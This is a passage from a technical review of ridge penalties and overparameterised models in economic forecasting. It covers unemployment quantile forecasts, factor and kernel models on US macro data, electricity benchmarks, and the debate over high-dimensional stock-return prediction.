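With a penalty, the linear model does about as well as the network. When validation chooses the index at the 95 per cent quantile, the linear model does better, with a test gain of 27.0 (12.2) at an index of 0.2, against 16.6 for the network. The researchers found nearly identical forecasts from the two versions for unemployment one year ahead and industrial production one month ahead, but published only charts of these.

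Without a penalty, the two versions differ most at the median, where the linear model's loss is 13 per cent above the naive loss and the network's is 50 per cent above it. The linear figure is roughly what least-squares theory implies if the predictors carry little signal. By Carriero and colleagues' formula for squared error, estimating 130 useless coefficients would make the typical error 17 per cent larger with 480 months of data and 10 per cent larger with 768. The network's extra loss suggests that hidden layers give it more ways to fit noise, which the penalty then has to suppress.

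The comparison has less power to detect useful nonlinearity than it may seem. The network's candidate slopes also include 1, so some of the models in the "network" columns may be linear. No hidden layer has more than 8 units. The paper gives standard errors for the difference between each version and the benchmark, but not for the difference between the two versions.

Other studies have found benefits from nonlinear models. *Modeling the distribution of key economic indicators in a data rich environment* reports that methods that select variables or allow for nonlinearity improve forecasts in the lower and middle parts of the distribution. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, compared quarterly unemployment forecasts for 2007 to 2019 with those of an autoregression, which uses only past unemployment. For forecasts two quarters ahead, a method that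 combines decision trees with linear corrections reduced the squared error by 50 per cent, and a neural network by 19 per cent.

One year ahead, the neural network's average gain was 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. But the network's gains were far less reliable. Goulet Coulombe measured this with the Sortino ratio, which divides a model's average gain by the typical size of its shortfalls against the benchmark, and found 0.5 for the neural network and 4.8 for the random forest. The network had three layers of 400 units and used early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training, instead of a ridge penalty. Its results don't show how a penalised network would do, but they suggest that nonlinearity can matter more at longer horizons than the charts of Chi and colleagues indicate.

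### Revised data and rare events

Chi and colleagues trained and tested on revised data. Each forecast uses only past months, but the figures for those months come from the latest release, a design that *Forecasting* (2020) calls "pseudo real time". Unemployment figures change little after publication. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), US statisticians revise an unemployment figure 1.9 times on average, compared with 12.9 times for payroll employment. Using revised data is therefore more of a problem for the predictors than for the target.

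Revisions could matter most in recessions, when the network seems to be most useful. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) describes a case outside the United States in which forecasts from real-time data underestimated unemployment during the Great Recession, while forecasts from revised data followed it more closely. Chi and colleagues also ignore the different publication delays of the predictors. A stricter test is possible because the monthly releases of the US dataset, which *MACROCAST* (2026) uses, go back to August 1999, just before the test period begins.

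Ortiz and Rodrigo ran a partial check of this kind. When they rebuilt their dataset from the releases available at each date, the gain from the disagreement index fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 per cent. But both models in that comparison use the same penalised series, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy those series lose in real time.

The test sample also contains few recessions, which makes the upper-tail gains uncertain. Only nine of the 70 differences between the network and the benchmark in the full test table are improvements of more than 1.65 standard errors. Six of them are at the 95 per cent quantile, two at the 90 per cent quantile and one at the 5 per cent quantile. These nine results are not independent, because neighbouring index values use similar models and the same months.

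Unemployment rose by more than ten percentage points in April 2020, but this jump has a limited effect on the comparison because the pinball loss is linear. When unemployment is far above both forecasts of the 95 per cent quantile, their losses differ by only 0.95 times the gap between the forecasts. The following months could matter more, because extreme values of the predictors can widen that gap. Chi and colleagues don't report results without 2020, but they show that forecasts trained on squared error became erratic after the pandemic began, while those trained on the pinball loss remained stable. Their chart labels the squared-error forecasts as ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, so the missing penalty may explain part of that contrast.

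The benchmark probably also makes the network look better than it is. Changes in unemployment tend to persist for several months, so an autoregression would be harder to beat than the unconditional quantile. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the other predictors and how much from unemployment's own past.

### One model per complexity level

Each row of the published tables describes one combination of architecture and $\lambda$, but the paper doesn't identify the combination. At the 90 per cent quantile, the network's entries for index 0.1 and 0.2 are identical in both samples, so the same model probably represents both levels.

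At index 0.1, the test differences for the 5 and 75 per cent quantiles are −0.10 (0.09) and −0.05 (0.48), so small that the network must have been producing almost exactly the naive forecast. In the validation sample, the same models had standard errors of 7.4 and 3.3, so their forecasts did vary then. The penalty may have driven their weights to zero at some point during the monthly updates. Zero can be a local minimum, as Ziyin and colleagues proved for deep linear networks, so a network that starts each month from last month's weights could remain stuck there. If this happened, the small gains at these quantiles partly reflect a training failure. At the same index, the linear version improved on the benchmark by 6.0 (4.4) and 4.2 (3.8).

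The study doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. The number of layers, the width, the slope and $\lambda$ can all change from one index value to the next, and the results don't show whether one hidden layer did better than two or none. The linear comparison can't show this because, with a single outcome, extra linear layers change only the amount of shrinkage. A direct test would keep the width and the activation fixed, vary the number of hidden layers, and tune $\lambda$ separately for each depth.

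## Other comparisons on economic, electricity and benchmark series

The unemployment test covers one country and mainly one series. Most wider comparisons apply the ridge penalty to linear or kernel models instead of neural networks, and few change only the penalty.

### Ridge and factor models

Economists' standard method for forecasting from a large panel of series is a factor model. It regresses the outcome by least squares on the first few principal components, which are the combinations of standardised predictors that vary most. It therefore keeps the whole least-squares coefficient along the strongest directions and drops the others, while ridge keeps the share $d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$ of the coefficient along every direction.

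The two methods give similar forecasts when the strong directions are much stronger than the weak ones. Suppose one factor accounts for half the variance of each of 130 predictors, and the other half is unrelated across series. With 240 months of data, $d_j^2$ is about 15,700 for the factor and at most about 360 for any other direction. A penalty of 2,400 keeps 87 per cent of the coefficient along the factor and no more than 13 per cent along the others. With ten times as many predictors and months, a penalty of 75,000 keeps 95 per cent along the factor and no more than 5 per cent along the others. Chi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin on this asymptotic equivalence.

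*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) reports that De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) found ridge, lasso and factor forecasts to be very similar.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They forecast US industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, using 134 monthly series that start in 1960. For each horizon, from one month to two years, they made 456 forecasts between 1980 and 2017. They refitted the models on an expanding window and retuned their settings every two years.

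The next table shows some of their results for unemployment. Each number is a model's root-mean-squared error divided by that of an autoregression, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than a forecast from past unemployment alone. They chose the settings of every model in the table by five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
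| Ridge, past unemployment only | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Factor model | 0.935 | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| Factor model with ridge | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.908 |
| Ridge on all predictors | 1.246 | 0.994 | 1.077 | 1.018 |
| Lasso on all predictors | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Kernel ridge, past unemployment only | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.869 | 0.852 |
| Kernel ridge on factors | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.817 | 0.795 |
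| Random forest on factors | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.785 |

Adding a ridge penalty to the factor model changed its error by less than 1 per cent at every horizon in the table. This is unsurprising, because a regression on a few factors, fitted to at least 240 months of data, has little variance for the penalty to reduce.

Ridge on all predictors did worse than the autoregression at three of the four horizons. A version that first replaced the predictors with all their principal components did much better, with relative errors of 0.898 at three months and 0.906 at twelve. Using all the components only rotates the data, which leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged, so ridge with the same $\lambda$ would give the same forecasts. The two versions must therefore have differed in something else, such as the scaling of the inputs, the number of lags or the chosen $\lambda$.

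The method used to choose $\lambda$ can substantially change forecast error. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tuned ridge on all predictors using only the last quarter of each training sample, its relative error at three months was 1.319, compared with 0.994 under five-fold cross-validation. For autoregressions and factor models, tuning on the last quarter also lowered the out-of-sample R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the forecasts explain) by about 1.4 percentage points relative to a standard information criterion, while five-fold cross-validation made almost no difference.

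Validation in time order is risky when the validation sample is short, because a recent stretch may contain no recession, and settings that suit calm years can fail when one begins. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues traced most of the damage for industrial production, unemployment and the interest-rate gap to recessions. A longer validation sample, such as the twenty years that Chi and colleagues used, reduces the problem.

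### Keeping all predictors or selecting a few

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tested whether only a few predictors matter, using a model that estimated from the data how many to include. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) reports that the model favoured a small set of predictors in only one of six applications. Giannone and his coauthors concluded that forecasters shouldn't assume sparsity without strong statistical evidence. The 2020 paper examines how sensitive such findings are to the prior. The lasso's advantage over ridge in the table might suggest that only a few predictors matter for unemployment, but it is a less direct test.

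Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found little support for variable selection across their five series. On average, ridge, lasso and mixtures of the two were no better than the factor model, and sparse models lowered the out-of-sample R² by up to 20 percentage points.

A single $\lambda$ may be a poor way to shrink predictors, even if many of them matter. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) compares four methods on two real datasets and one simulated from a factor model. In the simulated data, the most important component for the outcome was the twelfth largest by variance. Ridge and principal-component regression both shrank its coefficient almost to zero, even though cross-validation had chosen their settings. Partial least squares, which uses the outcome to build its components, kept it along with many useless ones. A Bayesian model with a separate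 amount of shrinkage for each component kept the important one and suppressed most of the rest.

In the Bayesian reading of ridge, giving each weight its own prior variance $\sigma_j^2$ also gives it its own penalty strength, $\lambda_j=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_j^2$, and the model estimates these variances along with the weights. A Bayesian neural network can do the same for its hidden weights, so that it shrinks useless units heavily and useful ones very little. *Bayesian neural networks for macroeconomic analysis* (Hauzenberger et al., 2025) does this with shrinkage priors in place of one common $\lambda$. The flexibility has a drawback in short samples, because a few hundred months of data must determine many penalty strengths instead of one, and the choice of prior matters more.

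### Gains from nonlinear models

The largest gains in the unemployment table come from nonlinear models. One of them, kernel ridge regression, is closely related to a penalised network. It replaces the entries of $XX^\top$ in the linear ridge formula with a nonlinear measure of how similar two months' predictors are,

$$K(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right),$$

where $b$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The forecast for a month with predictors $x$ is $k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $k(x)$ lists that month's similarity to each training month.

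The kernel ridge model is equivalent to a ridge regression on infinitely many fixed nonlinear functions of the predictors, so it is overparameterised at any sample size. With $\lambda=0$ it would fit every training month exactly, provided no two months had identical predictors. It resembles an infinitely wide random-feature model more than a trained network, because it does not adjust the nonlinear functions to the data.

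Forecasting twelve months ahead, kernel ridge had an error 12 per cent lower than linear ridge, both when the models used only past unemployment and when they used factors. One month ahead with factors, the two were practically equal. Random forests, which have no ridge penalty, achieved similar gains with factors, so the gains come mainly from nonlinearity. The penalty makes such a flexible model usable, but the study doesn't include an unpenalised kernel model that would show how much the penalty contributes.

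To isolate each feature's effect across all series, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared models that differed only in that feature. Nonlinearity raised the out-of-sample R² by up to 23 percentage points, with larger gains at longer horizons. The effect was smaller in Canadian data. In quarterly US data, the effect was significant for investment, income and inflation, but not for GDP or consumption.

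Earlier studies had mostly found that nonlinear models fit past data well but forecast badly, particularly for inflation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that those models overfitted and that modern regularisation solves the problem. Like Chi and colleagues, they found little benefit from nonlinearity for unemployment one month ahead, but the two studies' results differ at one year. Chi and colleagues used networks with at most 8 units per layer to forecast quantiles, which may explain some of the difference.

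Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated the test with two neural networks, one with a single hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and the other with a second layer of 16. With twelve factors and their lags as inputs, each network had more than 4,000 parameters, compared with about 240 months of data at the first forecast. The networks' gains were again largest at horizons of nine months or more. This shows that a heavily overparameterised network can forecast well, but they controlled overfitting by early stopping and averaging five training runs. Early stopping shrinks forecasts much as ridge does, at least in linear models, so the result supports shrinkage in general but doesn't show whether an explicit ridge penalty would have helped further.

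### Double descent in US data

Carriero and colleagues examined the opposite strategy of adding predictors until the model fits the training data exactly. Their double-descent curves for inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment start from an autoregression with one lag. The researchers then add the principal components of 122 series one at a time, in order of variance. With all 122 components, the model has 123 coefficients, still far fewer than the 399 training months.

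Adding synthetic copies of the whole panel raises the number of coefficients from 123 to 245, 367 and 489. The interpolation threshold lies between 367 and 489, so the peak and the second descent both depend on artificial predictors. The curves therefore don't show that adding hundreds of real economic series would produce the same descent.

Carriero and colleagues show that, for data driven by factors, benign overfitting depends mainly on $n/R$, the number of months divided by the effective number of weak directions. This ratio must be close to zero for benign overfitting to occur. With $p$ predictors and $k$ factors, $R$ is at most $p-k$, and correlation between the series-specific parts can lower it further. With 399 months, 122 predictors and eight factors, $n/R$ is at least 3.5. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 4,000 equally weak directions. Their estimates for the US panels are also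 far from the range where benign overfitting occurs.

### From synthetic predictors to ridge

Synthetic copies of each month's predictors supply the missing directions. Each copy keeps $g_t$, the part of month $t$'s predictors that the estimated factors explain, and adds fresh noise. Like the pure-noise predictors in linear theory, this noise acts as a ridge penalty, with strength $\tau$ equal to the sum of the series-specific variances.

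If $G$ is the matrix with rows $g_t^\top$, the forecast from the exact fit with the smallest coefficients therefore approaches

$$g_{\text{new}}^\top G^\top\big(GG^\top+\tau I\big)^{-1}y .$$

Carriero and colleagues call this a kernel ridge regression and describe it as borrowing from months with similar economic conditions. But its kernel is the inner product $g_t^\top g_s$, so the forecast is linear in the estimated factors. Their forecasting test also includes the latest value of the target series. Their estimator is algebraically equivalent to a ridge regression that penalises the factor coefficients but not the coefficient on the latest value.

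The benchmark is the standard factor model, fitted by least squares to the same factors and latest value. The test therefore isolates the effect of the ridge penalty, which makes it more informative here than most larger comparisons. A formula sets the penalty in advance, so it can't have been tuned to the test data.

The formula also determines how strong the penalty is. Leaving aside the latest value, a factor that accounts for a share $s_j$ of the panel's variance keeps the fraction

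$$\frac{ns_j}{ns_j+1-s}$$

of its least-squares coefficient, where $s$ is the share that all the factors explain together. The number of predictors cancels out. Suppose that the factors explain half the variance:

| Factor's share of the variance | Coefficient kept, 120 months | Coefficient kept, 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97% | 92% |
| 2% | 83% | 62% |

Carriero and colleagues used those window lengths. The penalty is mild in monthly data and noticeably stronger in quarterly data, where least squares is also less reliable. In linear theory, the best $\lambda$ depends on how predictable the target is, but this penalty doesn't, so a tuned penalty might do better for some series.

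### Frequent but small improvements

Carriero and colleagues forecast all 127 series in the monthly panel and repeated the test on a quarterly panel of 248 series. About 240 of the quarterly series had enough data to serve as predictors. The forecasts run from 1969 to 2025.

| Data and horizon | Targets with a lower error | Share of these gains that are significant | Significant gains, share of all targets | Average fall in root-mean-squared error |
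|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1 month | 92% | 34% | 31% | 1% |
| Monthly, 6 months | 99% | 54% | 53% | About 1% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 99% | 50% | 50% | About 1% |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 96% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters | 96% | 30% | 29% | About 3% |

The improvements are very common but small. A gain counts as significant if a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects equal accuracy. If the two methods were equally good, about 2.5 per cent of targets would show a significant gain by chance, so even the 9 per cent in the fourth row is above that rate. But the high win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the series move together and all the forecasts cover the same period.

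According to the paper's abstract, the gains increase with the forecast horizon. In the quarterly data, statistical significance increases with the horizon, but the average gain shrinks from 5 to about 3 per cent.

Persistent series benefited most. In the monthly data, the correlation between a series' persistence and its error relative to the benchmark was −0.34 at one month and −0.54 at six months. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's ability to find similar economic states. Since the forecast is linear in the factors, a simpler explanation is that persistent errors make least-squares coefficients noisier, so the penalty has more variance to remove.

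At the shortest monthly horizon, the average gain was 0.3 per cent before 1989, 0.5 per cent from 1989 to 2009 and 1.1 per cent after 2009. The quarterly gains rose more sharply, from 0.7 to 1.2 to 6.7 per cent. The last period includes the pandemic, when extreme values of the factors would have magnified any error in the unpenalised coefficients. Results without 2020 would show how much of the 6.7 per cent gain came from that year.

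This forecasting test includes no autoregression or naive benchmark, so the win rates don't show how often the penalised model beats a forecast from the series' own past. The test also omits an exact fit to the 240 real quarterly predictors. The penalised model's forecasts match those of an exact fit to infinitely many synthetic predictors, but that is a different model from an exact fit to the real ones.

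### Electricity and other long-horizon benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers usually test forecasting methods on much longer series, such as hourly electricity consumption, the temperature of electricity transformers, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. A model receives a window of past values and forecasts the next 96 to 720 time steps. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) cites studies from 2023 in which simple linear models matched or beat deep networks on these benchmarks.

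They then proved that several popular linear models, despite their different designs, can represent the same or nearly the same functions as ordinary linear regression. Least squares can therefore fit these models exactly with a formula, without gradient descent or a penalty. This unpenalised solution forecast better in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon.

The success of least squares here doesn't mean that penalties are unnecessary in short economic samples. A model that maps 720 past values to 336 future ones has about 242,000 weights, but each future step has its own regression with only 720 of them. One year of hourly data would supply about 7,700 training windows for each regression, or about 0.09 weights per window, far below the interpolation threshold of 1. Neighbouring windows overlap heavily, though, so they contain less information than the same number of independent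 observations.

The cases where least squares failed are more relevant. The next table gives mean squared errors for models that can represent the same functions, fitted either by formula or by gradient descent with early stopping. The models in the last two columns use instance normalisation, which standardises each window by its own mean and standard deviation before forecasting and reverses this step afterwards.

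| Series and horizon | Least squares | Gradient descent | Least squares, normalised | Gradient descent, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption, 720 steps | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Transformer data (ETTh1), 720 steps | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Transformer data (ETTh2), 720 steps | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Exchange rates, 720 steps | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.992 | 0.948 |

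For electricity consumption, the fitting method made almost no difference. For exchange rates, least squares without normalisation had nearly twice the error of gradient descent. Since both methods fit the same linear model, the difference must come from stopping training early, which acts much like a ridge penalty. The size of the effect is uncertain because the gradient-descent error had a standard deviation of 0.17 across runs.

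Normalisation helped even more on the second transformer dataset, cutting the least-squares error by 58 per cent. Toner and Darlow show that it forces the weights on past values to sum to one, so if the whole window shifts up by 10, the forecast does too. It also changes what a ridge penalty shrinks forecasts towards. A very strong penalty normally gives the same constant forecast for every window, but with normalisation the forecast approaches the mean of the latest window (plus a constant multiple of the window's standard deviation, if the intercept is unpenalised). For a series that drifts, the recent mean is usually a far better value to shrink towards. Ballarin's simulations showed how much shrinkage towards zero can harm forecasts of persistent series, and normalising each window is one way to avoid this.

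*TS-RSI* (2026) builds on this combination, using two forecasters with closed-form ridge solutions as starting points for improvement. One is a ridge regression on normalised windows. The other first subtracts the average value at each point of a repeating cycle, such as each hour of the week for electricity consumption, and adds it back after forecasting. With a strong penalty on all its weights, the second model forecasts the recent mean plus the usual cycle. Comparing the fitted model with that forecast would show whether the fitted weights improve the forecast, whereas a constant forecast would be too easy to beat on strongly seasonal data.

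One of Toner and Darlow's results raises doubt about the usual practice of leaving biases unpenalised. On the first transformer dataset at 720 steps, a normalised model called FITS had an error of 0.428, against 0.460 for least squares, although both can represent the same functions. FITS's design makes its bias learn much more slowly than its weights, so the bias stays small. Toner and Darlow believe this accidental restriction reduced overfitting on a small dataset. With instance normalisation, the bias no longer has to supply the average level of the series, so the main reason for exempting it from a penalty no longer applies.

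## Tests on stock-market returns

Monthly stock returns are among the hardest economic series to forecast, and most standard predictors have done little better than the historical average on later data. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that earlier models were too small to detect the predictability in returns. Their largest model fits 12,000 parameters to 12 months of data, and they reported that market timing improved as they added parameters. Critics have since disputed whether the added parameters capture any signal.

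### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

The model forecasts the excess return, which is the return on the US stock market minus the return on Treasury bills. It has 15 predictors: 14 standard series, such as the dividend yield, inflation and interest-rate spreads, and the previous month's market return. Kelly and colleagues expand the predictors $x_t$ into random Fourier features, which come in pairs:

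$$\sin(2\,\omega_i^\top x_t),\qquad \cos(2\,\omega_i^\top x_t).$$

Each $\omega_i$ has 15 entries, which are drawn from a standard normal distribution and then held fixed. Each $\omega_i$ gives two features, so 6,000 draws give 12,000 features. A ridge regression on these features produces the forecast.

The model has one hidden layer of random features, so the penalty applies only to the output weights, and the results may not carry over to a network that learns its hidden weights.

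Ridge forecasts depend on the features only through the similarity between months. Because $\sin a\sin b+\cos a\cos b=\cos(a-b)$, the similarity of two months with predictors $x$ and $x'$, averaged over $m$ pairs of features, is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\!\big(2\,\omega_i^\top(x-x')\big)\;\approx\;e^{-2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}.$$

With 6,000 pairs, the typical approximation error is below 0.01. The right-hand side is the kernel from the macroeconomic comparisons with $b=\tfrac12$. The 12,000-feature model is therefore close to a kernel ridge regression on 15 predictors, and adding another 12,000 features would hardly change its forecasts.

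### Why more features could help

If the expected return is an unknown smooth function of the predictors, a few random features can approximate it only crudely, and the part they miss acts as extra noise. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) proved in the working-paper version that, once features outnumber observations, each added feature improves expected accuracy and expected timing performance, and that a well-chosen ridge penalty improves both further. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem on model size follows the same logic.

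The proof assumes that the sum of squared true coefficients tends to a positive number, which means that a signal exists, so it can't show whether stock returns are predictable. It also assumes that returns and features have mean zero, so the theory needs no intercept. The empirical model had no intercept either, although actual stock returns have a positive mean.

### Profits from inaccurate forecasts

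Kelly and colleagues judge the model by a timing strategy in which an investor holds a position in the stock market each month equal to the forecast $\pi_t$. The strategy earns $\pi_tR_{t+1}$, where $R_{t+1}$ is the market's excess return the following month. Its Sharpe ratio is its average profit divided by the standard deviation of its profits.

The squared forecast error contains the same average profit:

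$$\mathbb E\big[(R_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\big]=\mathbb E[R_{t+1}^2]-2\,\mathbb E[\pi_tR_{t+1}]+\mathbb E[\pi_t^2].$$

Multiplying every forecast by five multiplies the average profit by five but the last term by 25. The Sharpe ratio stays the same because the average profit and the standard deviation of profits both grow fivefold. The next table shows this for a return with variance 1, where the true expected return explains 1 per cent of the variance. The R² compares the forecast's squared error with that of a zero forecast.

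| Forecast | Average profit | Average squared position | R² | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected return | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.34 |
| Five times the true expected return | 0.05 | 0.25 | −15% | 0.34 |

A model with a poor R² can still be useful to an investor who scales the positions down. Kelly and colleagues found a strongly negative R² for most of their models, alongside good timing results.

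A strategy's Sharpe ratio alone doesn't show timing ability, because a strategy based on a constant positive forecast has the same Sharpe ratio as the market. Researchers therefore regress the strategy's returns on the market's and test the intercept, called alpha, which is the average profit not explained by a constant holding in the market.

Kelly and colleagues report annual Sharpe-ratio improvements over buy-and-hold of roughly 0.47 for 1926 to 2020, with t-statistics near 3. The 0.47 appears to be the strategy's own Sharpe ratio rather than an improvement. Guo, Huang, Li and Yu re-ran the original design in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* and got a Sharpe ratio of 0.46, with an alpha t-statistic of 3.0, while the market's ratio was 0.51. The strategy could still be valuable alongside a holding in the market. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return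 Prediction*, Nagel (2025) reproduced an information ratio (alpha divided by the volatility that the market doesn't explain) of 0.30 for the ridgeless version. By the standard formula, the best mix of that version and the market would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59.

### Forecasts as weighted averages of recent returns

Nagel accepts that the strategy made money in the historical data but attributes the profit to a coincidence. With more features than months, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window, and a month gets more weight if its predictors resemble the current ones. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months usually get the most weight. The forecast therefore tends to follow recent returns, and trading on it is a momentum strategy.

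To see the mechanism in a simplified case, suppose the predictors move each month by a step of squared length $s$, at right angles to every earlier step. Two months that are $k$ months apart then have a similarity of $r^k$, with $r=e^{-2s}$, and the ridgeless weights are $r$ on the latest return and zero on all the others. The forecast is 0.82 times the latest return when the predictors are calm ($s=0.1$) and 0.14 times when they are volatile ($s=1$). For any given past returns, the strategy therefore takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile.

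The actual model spreads its weights more widely because Kelly and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the training window. Fallahgoul (2025) proved in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* that this step replaces the kernel with one that depends on the training data. Nagel found that a simple shift of the original kernel closely reproduces the effect. In the simplified case, the shift gives every month some positive weight.

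Nagel then built a strategy without features. It takes an average of the last 12 returns, with weights that decline steadily with age, and divides it by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the same months. Its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model. Controlling for this strategy reduced the large model's alpha by about two thirds and its t-statistic to 0.9. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

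Two experiments tested whether the model had learned that momentum was profitable. In the first, Nagel added an artificial component to returns so that they tended to reverse. The model still put positive weights on recent returns and lost money relative to the market. In the second, Nagel randomised the predictors to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their persistence and changing volatility. The alpha stayed nearly the same.

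In any ridge regression with a fixed penalty, including least squares, the weights on past outcomes depend only on the predictors, so the fact that the weights here don't depend on past returns isn't itself a fault. This can work well with a long sample, because the model can average the returns that followed months from decades ago that resemble the present. A 12-month window rarely contains months like the present one. Nagel reports the same mechanical pattern with windows of 60 and 120 months, which are still short for predictors that take years to move through their range.

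### Averaging, noisy predictors and a reply

Other critics questioned how the original paper combined results from its random draws. Kelly and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 sets of random weights, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each and averaged the ratios. According to Nagel, Berk (2023) objected that an investor can't achieve this average. When Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts before calculating performance, performance no longer rose with the number of features. Averaging the forecasts first helps small models most, because their forecasts vary most between draws.

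Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that an average of many small models is in effect a large one. A thousand draws of a two-feature model do use 2,000 features in total. But a forecaster could then get the benefit by averaging many small regressions, without fitting one with more parameters than observations. The dispute matters little at 12,000 features, because the forecasts barely differ between draws.

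Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, summarise two further objections. Buncic found that adding a constant to the model reverses the original pattern, so performance falls as features are added. Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) argued that extra predictors can add measurement noise, which may outweigh the better approximation.

Kelly and Malamud also rejected Nagel's comparison, arguing that he had designed the volatility-timed rule after seeing their results. Guo and colleagues avoid that problem by using a much older benchmark, the average return over the training window.

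### The missing intercept

Guo and colleagues added an unpenalised intercept to the 12,000-feature model and tested it on returns from 1931 to 2020. The benchmark strategy is a simple momentum strategy that holds a position equal to the average return over the last 12 months, so their explanation overlaps with Nagel's. The last two columns give the t-statistics of alpha relative to the market alone and relative to the market and the benchmark strategy together.

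| Forecast | R² against historical average | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with benchmark strategy | t, market | t, market and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.70 | – |
| Ridgeless | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| $\lambda$ chosen by validation | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 2.82 | 0.69 |
| $\lambda=1$ billion | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 0.91 |

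None of these models forecasts better than the historical average, and none has a significant alpha once the benchmark strategy is included. The R² lies between 0 and −0.02 in the full sample and in the periods before and after 1975. At a penalty of 1,000, the original authors' preferred value, the correlation with the benchmark strategy is 0.96 to 0.98. The benchmark strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market before 1975 (0.52 against 0.46) but a lower one afterwards (0.35 against 0.56).

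The preferred penalty is less extreme than it looks. It multiplies the sum of squared weights in a loss that averages the squared errors, so its effect depends on its size relative to the variance of the features. The standardised features have a total variance of about 12,000, spread over only 11 directions in a 12-month window, or about 1,100 per direction. A penalty of 1,000 therefore leaves roughly half the coefficient along an average direction, while a penalty of a billion leaves about a millionth.

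The ridgeless model's loss of 1 to 2 per cent is small but larger than the simplest theory predicts. With 1,000 independent features per observation, noise would add only 0.1 per cent to the squared error. But neighbouring months have similar features, so noise from recent returns still affects the forecast.

Without an intercept, the original model has to produce the average return through its slopes. It can do this because slow-moving predictors leave many features almost constant over 12 months, so those features can act as an intercept. Kelly and Malamud defended the omission by noting that the average raw monthly return is only 0.007. But the model uses returns divided by their recent standard deviation, and Guo and colleagues calculate that these average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

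To separate the two parts of the forecast, let $z_t$ be the features, $\bar z$ their average in the training window and $\bar R$ the average return. The model with an intercept forecasts

$$\bar R+(z_t-\bar z)^\top\hat\beta .$$

If the researcher centres the features but leaves out the intercept, the fitted slopes are the same and only the second term remains. This isolates what the features contribute beyond the average return. Guo and colleagues report its performance for the 12-month window:

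| Penalty | Sharpe ratio, original design | Sharpe ratio, centred features | t, market, centred features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.67 |
| $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 0.46 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| Chosen by validation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Centring removes most of the performance, so the average return is clearly important, but it may not fully explain the original results. The original design's returns have a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the benchmark strategy in these three cases, and the ridgeless version's alpha still has a t-statistic of 1.9 after controlling for the benchmark.

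The evidence for the features is stronger with longer training windows. With 120 months of training data, the centred ridgeless model has an alpha t-statistic of 2.3, or 2.2 after controlling for the benchmark strategy. With an intercept, the t-statistic after the same control is also about 2.2. Guo and colleagues advise caution, because the result with an intercept isn't significant at the 5 per cent level in either half of the sample and they tried three window lengths with many penalties. Choosing the penalty by validation lowers the t-statistic to 1.9.

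### When the best penalty is infinite

If the features contain no signal, the best penalty $\lambda$ is infinite and the best forecast is the historical average, because shrinking the slopes causes no bias and every increase in $\lambda$ reduces variance. For independent predictors of equal variance, this result follows from the formula for the best $\lambda$ in linear models, and Guo and colleagues prove it for unequal variances too.

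A very weak signal would give almost the same result as no signal. If the predictors are independent, the model has 1,000 parameters per observation and the signal's variance is 1 per cent of the noise variance, even the best penalty lowers the excess error by only about 0.001 per cent relative to a constant forecast. Tests with 12 months of data therefore can't distinguish an unpredictable market from one whose predictability is too weak to learn.

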